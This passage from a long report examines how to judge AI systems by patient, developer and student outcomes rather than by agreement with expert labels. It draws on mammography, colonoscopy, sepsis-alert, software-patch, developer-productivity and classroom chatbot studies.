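| Survivors among them | 12 | 64 | 76 |
| Weight for each patient | 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 | 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 | |
| Survivors after weighting | 60 | 80 | 140 |

Counting the matching patients without weights gives a survival rate of 76%, which is too high because most of them come from the healthier group. The weights restore the two groups to their proper sizes and give an estimate of 70% (140 out of 200).

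### What the estimate assumes

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that researchers can evaluate a policy this way, without trying it on anyone, if two conditions hold. The first is that doctors had no unrecorded reasons for choosing a treatment that also affected the outcome. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a doctor's intuition as an example of such a reason. Suppose the 20 treated patients in the sicker group were the ones who looked strongest at the bedside, and treating all 100 would save 50 instead of 60. The true value would then be 65%, and nothing in the records would reveal the error. Researchers can calculate how far the estimate would move for a given amount of influence from unrecorded reasons, but they have to decide how much influence is plausible.

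The second condition is that, for every kind of patient, doctors sometimes chose each treatment the AI might advise. If they had never treated anyone in the sicker group, the records could not show what treatment would do for it. If they had treated only one, that patient's outcome would stand for all 100, and the estimate would be 90% if the patient lived and 40% if the patient died. Rhee had a version of this problem with the stroke records. Weighting would have left an effective sample of about 94 patients out of 44,894 (0.21%), so the main analysis used another method.

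*Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) points out that recording more about each patient helps with the first condition but can make the second harder to meet. The more finely researchers divide patients, the more likely they are to find a group in which every patient received the same treatment. Other methods rely more on modelling the outcome. Several methods can agree and still be wrong, and *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that even when methods agree, researchers still need to check the assumptions those methods share.

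The second condition is a particular problem for an AI that may be better than doctors. Records contain less evidence about advice the more it differs from what doctors already do, and the least about advice they have never followed.

Randomising treatment meets both conditions. If researchers assign treatment by a coin toss, every patient has a 50% chance of each option, so every weight is 2, and a doctor's intuition can't affect the choice. Researchers can use an old treatment trial to evaluate a new AI if the trial recorded the information the AI needs. But randomisation can't fix a badly chosen outcome. An AI that left sick people without care could still score well in a trial that measured cost instead of health.

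*V*(π) also assumes that patients receive what the AI advises, which often didn't happen in the Kenyan trial. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial to find out what happens when clinicians are free to ignore a model.

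## Evidence from deployed systems and from linked models

Hospitals often start using an AI before anyone has run a randomised trial of it. Researchers can still study its effects by comparing patients examined with and without the AI, or results from before and after a hospital adopted it. They can also build a model that combines the AI's accuracy with findings from earlier treatment trials.

### Breast screening in Germany

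*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI tagged the least suspicious 57% of mammograms as normal. If a radiologist cleared one of the most suspicious 1.5%, the AI displayed a warning and marked the area of concern.

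The researchers did not randomise anyone. For each mammogram, each radiologist chose between software that displayed the AI's output and their usual software. A woman was in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists chose the AI software.

Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the comparison group, a difference of about 8%. After statistical adjustment, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, a difference of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Radiologists called back about the same share of women in both groups.

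The adjustment mattered so much because of a habit that the researchers had not expected. Radiologists could see which mammograms had a "normal" tag before they chose their software. Some read those in the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI software at first lacked a useful zoom feature. The comparison group therefore had more of the mammograms that were likely to show cancer:

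| | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mammograms without a "normal" tag | 40.6% | 46.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 of these | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms with a "normal" tag | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women overall | 6.4 | 6.0 |

Among mammograms without the tag, the detection rate was 25% higher in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues replaced their planned analysis with one that used the tag and the radiologists' identities to estimate how likely each mammogram was to be read with the AI. The new analysis gave the most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to be read with or without it.

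This correction is sensible but may be incomplete, because it divided mammograms only into "normal" and "not normal". Among those not tagged normal, 3.7% in the AI group and 3.3% in the comparison group were suspicious enough to trigger a warning. These figures aren't adjusted for who read the images, but if the imbalance remained after weighting, the AI group had more cancers to find. The researchers also tried their method on a comparison that the AI could not have affected. They found a difference of 0.8%, with a confidence interval from −10% to +12%, so a sizeable bias is still possible.

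The warnings provide more direct evidence, which doesn't depend on comparing the two groups. In the AI group, doctors diagnosed 204 cancers (0.8 per 1,000 women) after a radiologist had cleared the mammogram, seen the warning and changed their mind. The other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway, but the AI probably increased detection.

It is less clear whether the women benefited. There was one extra cancer per 1,000 women, but about 0.6 per 1,000 were extra cancers in situ, which are more likely to be harmless. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. The researchers, who include staff of the company that makes the AI, call for "urgent efforts" to add it to screening guidelines. But they have not yet reported interval cancers, the main outcome of the MASAI trial.

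Interval cancers could also show whether radiologists trusted the "normal" tag too much. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among the tagged mammograms, compared with about 36 expected at the comparison group's rate. They typically spent 16 seconds on a tagged mammogram and 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor a warning. They may have looked less carefully, or there may have been fewer cancers to find.

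A hospital can check an AI's accuracy more safely by first running it without letting it affect care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes such a test of Google's mammography AI on 9,266 cases at 12 British sites. The new data differed enough from the earlier test data that the threshold for flagging a mammogram needed resetting. But this kind of test can't show how radiologists will behave once they see the AI's output.

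### What happens when the AI is switched off

Four Polish clinics began using AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of ACCEPT, a trial that used it on some days and not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined only colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

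Doctors who come to rely on an AI may search less carefully without it. Measuring label agreement can't detect this, because it scores only the AI's output. An AI could match every label on a set of stored videos and still make the doctors who use it worse at working alone.

Such an effect could also make the AI look more useful than it is, as in the fracture trial that switches its AI on and off. After doctors in Poland began using the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with it and 22.4% without it. Comparing only those two figures would suggest that the AI had raised detection by 2.9 percentage points, but doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before they had the AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in published trials may have arisen this way.

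But the same figures could also arise if the later patients had fewer adenomas. AI normally raises detection, yet even the AI-assisted rate was lower than the rate before the clinics introduced AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why doctors had referred more than a third of the patients.

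In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the extra work may also have tired the doctors. He doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. A change of habit would still matter to patients examined without the AI, but it might be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

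A Norwegian study found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and recorded how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
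| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any reliance they had on it may have worn off. The Norwegian study also left out the smallest polyps, and in Poland the number of advanced adenomas per patient did not change. The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss either, since its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the study, which could have hidden any harm from the AI.

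### Alerts for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors try to treat within hours. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis alert from Epic, which sells electronic record systems, before outside researchers had published much about it. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* describes a later check by Wong and colleagues, in which the alert identified only 33% of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. Its AUC was 0.63. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other checks gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

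According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022 and trains it on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The new version is much better than the first at separating patients with sepsis from those without it, but staff receive many alerts, and most are still false alarms because sepsis is uncommon. These figures don't show whether the model saves lives.

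Studies of two other alerts did measure deaths. The study of the first, TREWS, covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours. But this compares fast responses with slow ones, so it doesn't measure the effect of having the alert. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* notes that clinicians may respond faster to patients who are obviously ill, or on better-staffed shifts. The first would make the alert look less useful than it is, and the second would make it look more useful.

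Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied the other alert, COMPOSER, in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*. They compared patients with sepsis treated before and after two emergency departments introduced it, 6,217 in total. With the alert in use, the death rate was 17% lower than expected from past trends. That is a large effect for an alert whose main purpose is to speed up treatment. Research on sepsis links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. If that is a relative increase, treatment would have to start nearly five hours earlier, on average across all patients, to cut deaths by 17%. The alert may have helped in other ways, such as prompting closer monitoring, but something unrelated to it may also have improved at the same time.

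One way to check a before–after result is to subtract any change at similar hospitals or wards that did not get the AI. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a different tool whose before–after results showed fewer deaths, but after this correction the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The same review describes two randomised studies of sepsis tools, one that found fewer deaths and one that found no material effect. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports a cluster randomised trial in Thailand in which 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour with an alert, compared with about 60% without it. This improvement in a process measure is much easier to believe than a 17% fall in deaths.

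### Joining separate studies in a model

When no trial has followed patients from the test to the outcome, researchers can combine accuracy results with studies of doctors' decisions and treatment trials, an approach called *linked evidence*.

In *Methods for the evaluation of biomarkers in patients*, Selby, Banks and Gregory (2018) discuss a plan to cut CT scans after testicular cancer treatment from five over three years to two in the first year. By following patients, researchers could learn how many recurrences doctors would miss at first and how advanced those cancers would be when found. If good evidence on treatment at each stage already existed, researchers could combine it with these findings in a model, without running a new trial.

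A sepsis alert shows how such a model works. Suppose that 1,000 patients have sepsis and 200 of them would die under usual care. The inputs below are invented, except that the fourth starts from the 4% figure:

| Input | Best estimate | Plausible range | Deaths averted across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients whom the alert identifies before staff do | 30% | 20% to 40% | 1.6 to 3.2 |
| Share of these whom doctors treat sooner | 50% | 20% to 80% | 1.0 to 3.8 |
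| Time gained | 2 hours | 1 to 3 hours | 1.2 to 3.6 |
| Fall in the risk of death for each hour gained | 4% | 0% to 6% | 0 to 3.6 |

With the best estimates, doctors treat 150 patients two hours sooner. We would expect 30 of them to die under usual care, and an 8% reduction averts 2.4 of those deaths. The last column shows the results of changing one input at a time while keeping the others at their best estimates. Researchers should also change the inputs together, because several could be wrong at once. With every input at its highest value, the alert averts about 11.5 deaths. A common way to vary the inputs together is to draw them all at random from their ranges thousands of times and look at the spread of results.

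In this example, the fourth input matters most because it is the only one that could remove the benefit entirely. It comes from comparing patients who received treatment earlier with those who received it later, not from a randomised trial. Late treatment and death may be correlated partly because some patients are both harder to diagnose and more likely to die.

The model also assumes that the patients whom the alert helps are typical. If they were milder cases, like many of the extra cases that a more sensitive test finds, the alert would avert fewer deaths. A fuller model would subtract the harm from false alarms, such as unnecessary antibiotics. Researchers can calculate how much harm each false alarm would have to cause to cancel the benefit, and judge whether that is realistic.

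Changing a model's inputs can't reveal an effect that the model leaves out. For example, a model of AI for colonoscopy would omit any loss of doctors' skill unless its builders had thought to include it.

How doctors will respond is often the hardest step to estimate. In one trial that Selby and colleagues describe, women whose babies were small for their stage of pregnancy were supposed to have fewer scans, but more than half had more scans than planned. Researchers have seldom recorded how doctors respond to AI. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (Wadie, Zakher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of AI that reads images at or near the bedside. Only four recorded what clinicians did in response, and none measured patient outcomes.

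Health-technology assessments, which advise health systems on what to buy, often rely on linked evidence. *Methodological review reveals essential gaps and inconsistencies in clinical claims* (Dinnes, Davenport and colleagues, 2025) is a British review of 45 assessments of tests, which covered 50 questions. Nearly all of them (98%) described where the test would fit into patients' care, but only 56% made it easy to identify how the test was supposed to help or harm anyone. In 54%, at least one proposed effect had no matching outcome in the plan, most often an effect on speed or confidence. For example, an assessment might list earlier treatment as an effect of a test but include no plan to measure when treatment started.

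Dinnes and colleagues also found four kinds of effect missing from their group's earlier list, two on people other than the patient and two on the organisation providing care. In the MASAI trial, AI saved radiologists' time, which is an effect on the organisation.

### Weighing errors with net benefit

Evaluators who don't have enough evidence for a full model can still weigh false alarms against missed cases. *Net benefit* is a standard way to do this:

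net benefit = TP/*n* − FP/*n* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, *n* is the number of patients, and *p* is the lowest risk of disease at which one would treat. Someone who would treat at a 10% risk accepts treating nine people without the disease for each person who has it. A false positive therefore counts one-ninth as much as a true positive (*p*/(1 − *p*) = 0.1/0.9 = 1/9).

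Suppose that an AI tests 1,000 patients and gives 40 true positives and 100 false positives. At *p* = 10%, its net benefit is 0.040 − 0.100 × 1/9, or 0.029. That is as good as finding 29 sick people in every 1,000 with no false alarms. The table compares it with a more cautious AI:

| | True positives | False positives | Net benefit at *p* = 10% | Net benefit at *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 40 | 100 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
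| More cautious AI | 35 | 30 | 0.032 | 0.033 |

Sensitivity and specificity alone would not show which AI is better, because that also depends on how unpleasant the treatment is. The first AI is better if the treatment is mild and people would accept it at a risk of 5%, while the cautious AI is better if the treatment is unpleasant enough that people want it only at a risk of 10% or higher.

Net benefit weighs errors by their consequences, but it still uses a label to identify them. If 20 of the first AI's 100 false positives were sick people whom the expert had missed, its true net benefit at *p* = 10% would be 0.051, not 0.029. Net benefit also gives full credit for finding a harmless tumour if a biopsy confirms that it is cancer.

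### When a surrogate can stand in for the outcome

The PRAIM and colonoscopy studies measured detection, which is only a surrogate for better health. Researchers need several kinds of evidence before they can use a surrogate in place of a patient-important outcome.

A surrogate has to predict the outcome, and improving the surrogate has to improve the outcome. Patients of doctors with higher adenoma detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later or die of it, but those doctors may also inspect the bowel more carefully and remove dangerous polyps more completely. An AI that pointed out only tiny polyps would raise the detection rate without providing any of those benefits. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* therefore warns against concluding that AI prevents cancer just because it increases adenoma detection.

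Stronger evidence comes from randomised trials that measure both the surrogate and the outcome. If the surrogate is good, trials with larger effects on it should also have larger effects on the outcome. Researchers can use these trials to estimate how much the surrogate must improve before they can expect patients to benefit. They can also leave out one trial at a time and check whether the others predict its result. The breast screening trials that linked falls in advanced cancer to falls in deaths are an example.

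Even then, the new test has to work in much the same way as the interventions in those trials. The surrogate could also miss a harm. For example, doctors using AI for colonoscopy remove about 11% to 39% more polyps that could not have become cancer, and the adenoma detection rate doesn't include them.

No randomised trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer or deaths. The fall in adenoma detection in the Polish study likewise doesn't prove that patients came to harm. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* points to large studies such as ACCEPT as a way to find out whether changes in detection affect how many people develop bowel cancer or die of it.

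## Outcome measures for AI in software and teaching

Hospitals can count deaths and strokes, but software companies and schools have no single measure that settles whether an AI has helped. Researchers in both fields have still compared how well an AI's output scores with what happens when people use it, and they have found gaps like those in medicine. The medical terms carry over roughly as follows:

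| | Software | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Reference label | The result of a set of automated tests | The answer key |
| Process measure | Code written, or changes submitted and accepted | Practice problems solved with the AI's help |
| Outcome | Finished software that people use, and the hours it takes to make | What students can later do without the AI |

### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A problem counts as solved if the AI's code change passes a set of automated tests.

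A project's maintainers decide which patches to accept, and they consider more than whether a patch passes the tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already accepted. Nobody told them who had written each patch.

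The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches, so even a perfect AI might not have scored much higher. METR therefore divided each AI's approval rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. After this correction, the AI models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The baseline is imprecise because it comes from 47 patches, but not by enough to explain the gap.

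Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the program or did not fix the problem. The gap therefore comes partly from the AI's code and partly from tests that check less than a maintainer does. The models had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their code after feedback, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of better work. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

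Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write tests to check one particular change, so a correct solution that works differently may fail. METR found little sign of this when maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The tests had rejected an acceptable patch for only one problem. But overly strict tests become a bigger problem as AI improves, because when an AI solves nearly every problem, most of its remaining failures will come from faulty tests.

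A maintainer's approval is still an expert's opinion, and in this study it was hypothetical. But it is closer to the outcome than a test result is, because a patch that maintainers reject never reaches the project's users.

### How long real tasks take

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier randomised trial by METR. Sixteen developers listed tasks they planned to do on projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each of the 246 tasks, the researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI. They measured the time the developer spent on the task, including any changes after a colleague's review.

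| | Time needed when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the measured result runs from 2% to 39% more time. A process measure would have made AI look helpful, because developers wrote 47% more lines of code with it, relative to how long they had expected the tasks to take.

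Both the AI and its users seem to have contributed to the slowdown. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the AI lacked much of the unwritten knowledge the developers had built up. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. But they were free not to use it, so it could slow them down only if they misjudged when it would help or preferred an easier task to a faster one. Some said that working with AI took less effort.

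This result is now mainly of historical interest. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the increase.

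The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50. The first trial had some of the same problems. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he had not submitted tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI.

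When developers hold tasks back before randomisation, the comparison is still fair for the remaining tasks, but it leaves out those where AI may help most. Abandoning tasks after randomisation is worse because it makes the two groups different. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. If developers mostly abandoned slow tasks, the average time without AI would look too short. METR is considering randomising developers instead of tasks, which would remove the reason to hold back particular tasks but deter even more of the people who rely on AI from taking part.

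### From written code to software that people use

A faster developer helps other people only if the extra work reaches them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table shows how much each activity rose 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

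| | Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types | Agents that write code alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 10% | 20% |

When the researchers add agents that work on their own, the combined increase is 180% for commits, 50% for projects and 30% for releases.

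In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that the researchers blame human bottlenecks. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, including 40 hours of writing code. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, the release takes 70 hours, and a team working the same hours can make 43% more releases. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the team could make only 67% more, because people would still spend 60 hours on design, review and testing.

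Demirer and colleagues also fitted a model of this process to the autocomplete results. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code entering each stage and the human work done on it. A value of zero would mean that each piece of code needs a fixed amount of human work, and a value well above 1 that more code could largely make up for less human work. The estimate suggests a strong bottleneck, but the researchers call the model highly stylised, and other causes could produce a similar pattern. For example, AI may write wordier code, which would raise the line count without adding anything useful.

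The study was not randomised, and developers may adopt new tools just as they become busier. To check for this, the researchers looked at developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI. Their commits rose by 23% in the long run, compared with 109% for AI agents. The figures for releases are less certain than those for commits. They exclude anyone who had released nothing in the weeks before adopting AI, including people whom AI helped to release something for the first time.

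The increase in commits is compatible with the slowdown in METR's first trial. Developers can make more commits by working longer or splitting their work into smaller commits, and many in this study used newer AI than those in METR's trial. Among early users of Claude Code, one of the agents, the effect rose sharply when a better model came out.

The researchers also examined app stores, where downloads and ratings show whether anyone uses the software. Apple's store gained 30,000 to 50,000 apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months did not rise. Downloads of new apps did not rise on Google's store either, and on the Chrome extension store they continued to fall.

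On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence that the extra apps are not giving people choices that suit them better. That conclusion seems too strong. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least 10 ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least 10 ratings would still rise by a third. Some people might then have switched to apps they liked more without using apps more overall.

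The bottleneck could be finishing and polishing the apps, or the limited time people have to discover and use them. The study can't show which, and it covers little more than a year of AI agents. It also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which never appears in an app store.

### Practice with a chatbot, then an exam without it

In teaching, an AI can lower the outcome while raising the process measure. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a randomised trial at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a guarded version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. All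 of them then took an exam without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results, compared with students who practised without AI:

| | Practice problems solved correctly | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Guarded chatbot | 127% more | About the same |

The ordinary chatbot lowered students' exam scores, and the guarded one brought no measurable gain. A school that looked only at practice scores would prefer either chatbot to none.

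Bastani and colleagues think students used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch, which would mean the harm came mainly from how they used it. But the AI's design influenced that use, since the guarded version, which gave hints, largely prevented the harm. That version also drew on material from teachers, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails, generative AI can harm education*, so the trial can't show whether the hints or the teachers' material made the difference.

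Like METR's developers, the students who used AI overestimated how much it had helped them. In both fields, then, asking users whether an AI works is a poor substitute for measuring the outcome.

The trial took place in one school and used AI from 2023. Its exam came soon after practice, so the scores are only a surrogate for what students will remember years later. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper that has not yet been peer reviewed, raises the same concern as the trial. FutureEd describes the paper as part of growing evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning.

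### How far the comparison with medicine goes

Like a medical test, an AI's output in software and teaching helps only through what people do with it. A patch is useless if maintainers reject it, just as an accurate scan is useless if surgeons ignore it. Teaching differs from medicine because a student gains little from a correct answer that someone else worked out, whereas a patient benefits from a correct diagnosis whoever makes it. The closest medical parallel is that Polish doctors who used AI for colonoscopy may have lost skill, though the patients examined with AI could still benefit from the polyps it found.

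Software also lacks an outcome measure that everyone accepts. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly programmers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes it easy to do things that were not worth doing before. A researcher might quickly build an interactive chart that would once have taken days but adds little to the project.

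Even the lower figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public results of only two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

Researchers can usually follow a patient who had a medical test, but the effects of software are spread over many people, most of whom the developer never meets. A small improvement to a popular program might save a million people a few seconds each, and badly written code might take up a week of another developer's time two years later. METR's trial measured neither effect, because it recorded only how long the person doing the task took.

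People have limited time for apps, so a new app may succeed by taking users from an old one. A trial that gave AI to half of all app developers might find that their apps gained users, even if people used apps no more than before and liked them no better. In medicine, one patient's recovery rarely prevents another's. Teaching is closer to medicine because researchers can test the student who used the AI, but a school that grades on a curve would have the same problem as the app trial.

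## When outcomes should replace expert labels, and when they should not

Following patients costs far more than comparing an AI's answers with stored labels, so evaluators need to know when it is worth the cost.

### The case for replacing labels

The argument for judging AI by outcomes has three premises:

1. People use an AI to gain some benefit, so evaluators should measure that benefit.
2. Agreement with expert labels cannot show that an AI is better than the experts.
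3. Greater accuracy often fails to improve people's outcomes.

A critic can accept the first premise and still deny that evaluators should judge every part of a system by the final benefit. The maker of a thermometer has to show that it measures temperature, but whether patients with a fever recover depends on their doctors and drugs. Similarly, an article in The Pathologist calls a randomised trial for every new laboratory test an "extremely exaggerated" demand. It proposes trials for tests that select patients for a therapy, and says many others could rely on accuracy studies. This is convincing where doctors already know what to do with the result, but less so for an AI that reports something new, such as a high risk of sudden death in a person whose heart pumps normally.

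The second premise matters only if the AI might be better than its labels. Suppose nurses in an emergency department miss one in five fractures that a radiologist would find. An AI that only matched the radiologist would help them a great deal, and evaluators could show this with the radiologist's labels. Evaluators can also measure accuracy beyond the expert's by using a better label, such as a biopsy result.

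The third premise is the weakest as a general claim, because most trials of ordinary tests were too small to show whether patients benefited. When a more accurate test clearly failed to help, the reason was often something researchers could have checked beforehand, such as the lack of any treatment for fainting. This supports studying each step between the answer and the outcome, which may not require measuring the outcome itself.

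Researchers seldom study even those steps. Ocker-Serger, Livingstone and colleagues (2026), in *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics*, excluded 389 publications that reported only technical measures such as accuracy. Of the 33 studies they found that went further, only one had observed a change in how doctors managed patients.

The three premises therefore show that label agreement is enough only if the labels are right about the cases that matter, people will act on the AI's answers, and acting on them is known to help. They don't justify abandoning expert labels.

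### Objections to measuring outcomes

Outcome studies are weakest at detecting rare harms. If an AI advises 1,000 people and none comes to serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be 3 in 1,000, since a study of that size would have about a 5% chance of seeing no cases at that rate. Among a million users, the same rate would mean serious harm to 3,000 people. Experts can instead write test cases about a rare emergency, give them to the AI hundreds of times, and label the answers without putting anyone at risk. An AI that has done well in a trial therefore still needs this kind of testing.

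Another objection is that outcomes depend on the AI's users as well as on the AI. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians often ignored good advice, so patients' results alone could not show whether the model or its use was at fault. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat this as a reason to evaluate people and AI together. They cite research in which making an AI more accurate could make people and the AI perform worse together, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong.

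Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of evaluation. Developers would use cheap tests of the AI alone for basic screening, simulated users to improve the design, and real people when a system is close to deployment. The researchers acknowledge that simulated users don't reproduce the tiredness, biases and variety of real ones. As a first experiment, they suggest having programmers solve real software problems alone or with AI, and testing their unaided ability before and after. Those tests could show whether the programmers lose skill, as doctors in the Polish colonoscopy clinics may have.

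This is a good answer for a hospital that wants to know what will happen if it buys the software. A developer who wants to improve the software needs more detail, so researchers should also record what the AI advised and what people did. The result may not carry over to users with different training. Part of Kulveit and colleagues' case is about values, since they argue that contests between AI and people encourage companies to replace workers. Someone who disagrees with that argument could still accept team performance as the right measure for an AI that people supervise.

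Treatment also makes some outcomes impossible to observe by changing them, and people disagree about others because they want different things from the AI. More patients or longer follow-up can't solve either problem.

### When the AI changes before the results arrive

The most practical objection is that trials take years, while developers replace their models within months. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 publications on language models in medicine, of which only 84 were randomised trials. In trials that named their model, the typical model was 21 months old at publication, compared with three months in preprints, which researchers post before peer review.

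Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of model more than the length of trials. Of the 58 trials that named a model, 62% used a model family that its developer had stopped updating. The other 22 used models about as recent as those in other kinds of study. But a model can be current when a trial starts and discontinued by the time the results appear, so slow trials could produce the same pattern. The researchers also seem to treat each study as if it had used the newest release of the family it names. If so, a slow trial of GPT-4 would look up to date whichever release it had used.

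Accuracy studies go out of date too. In NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025), a committee advising England's health service considered an economic model that used a specificity of 67% to 75% for one product, Rayvolve, and 87% for staff working without AI. The figures came from different studies, and the manufacturer objected that the Rayvolve study had tested an outdated version. Another study of Rayvolve showed better results, and the committee decided the product could still be worth its cost.

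Readers may also apply an old result to all AI. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) estimate in *Frontier Lag* that 52.5% of the abstracts they checked contained conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) suggests evaluating a fixed version of a model, but the results don't show a hospital whether the next version will work as well.

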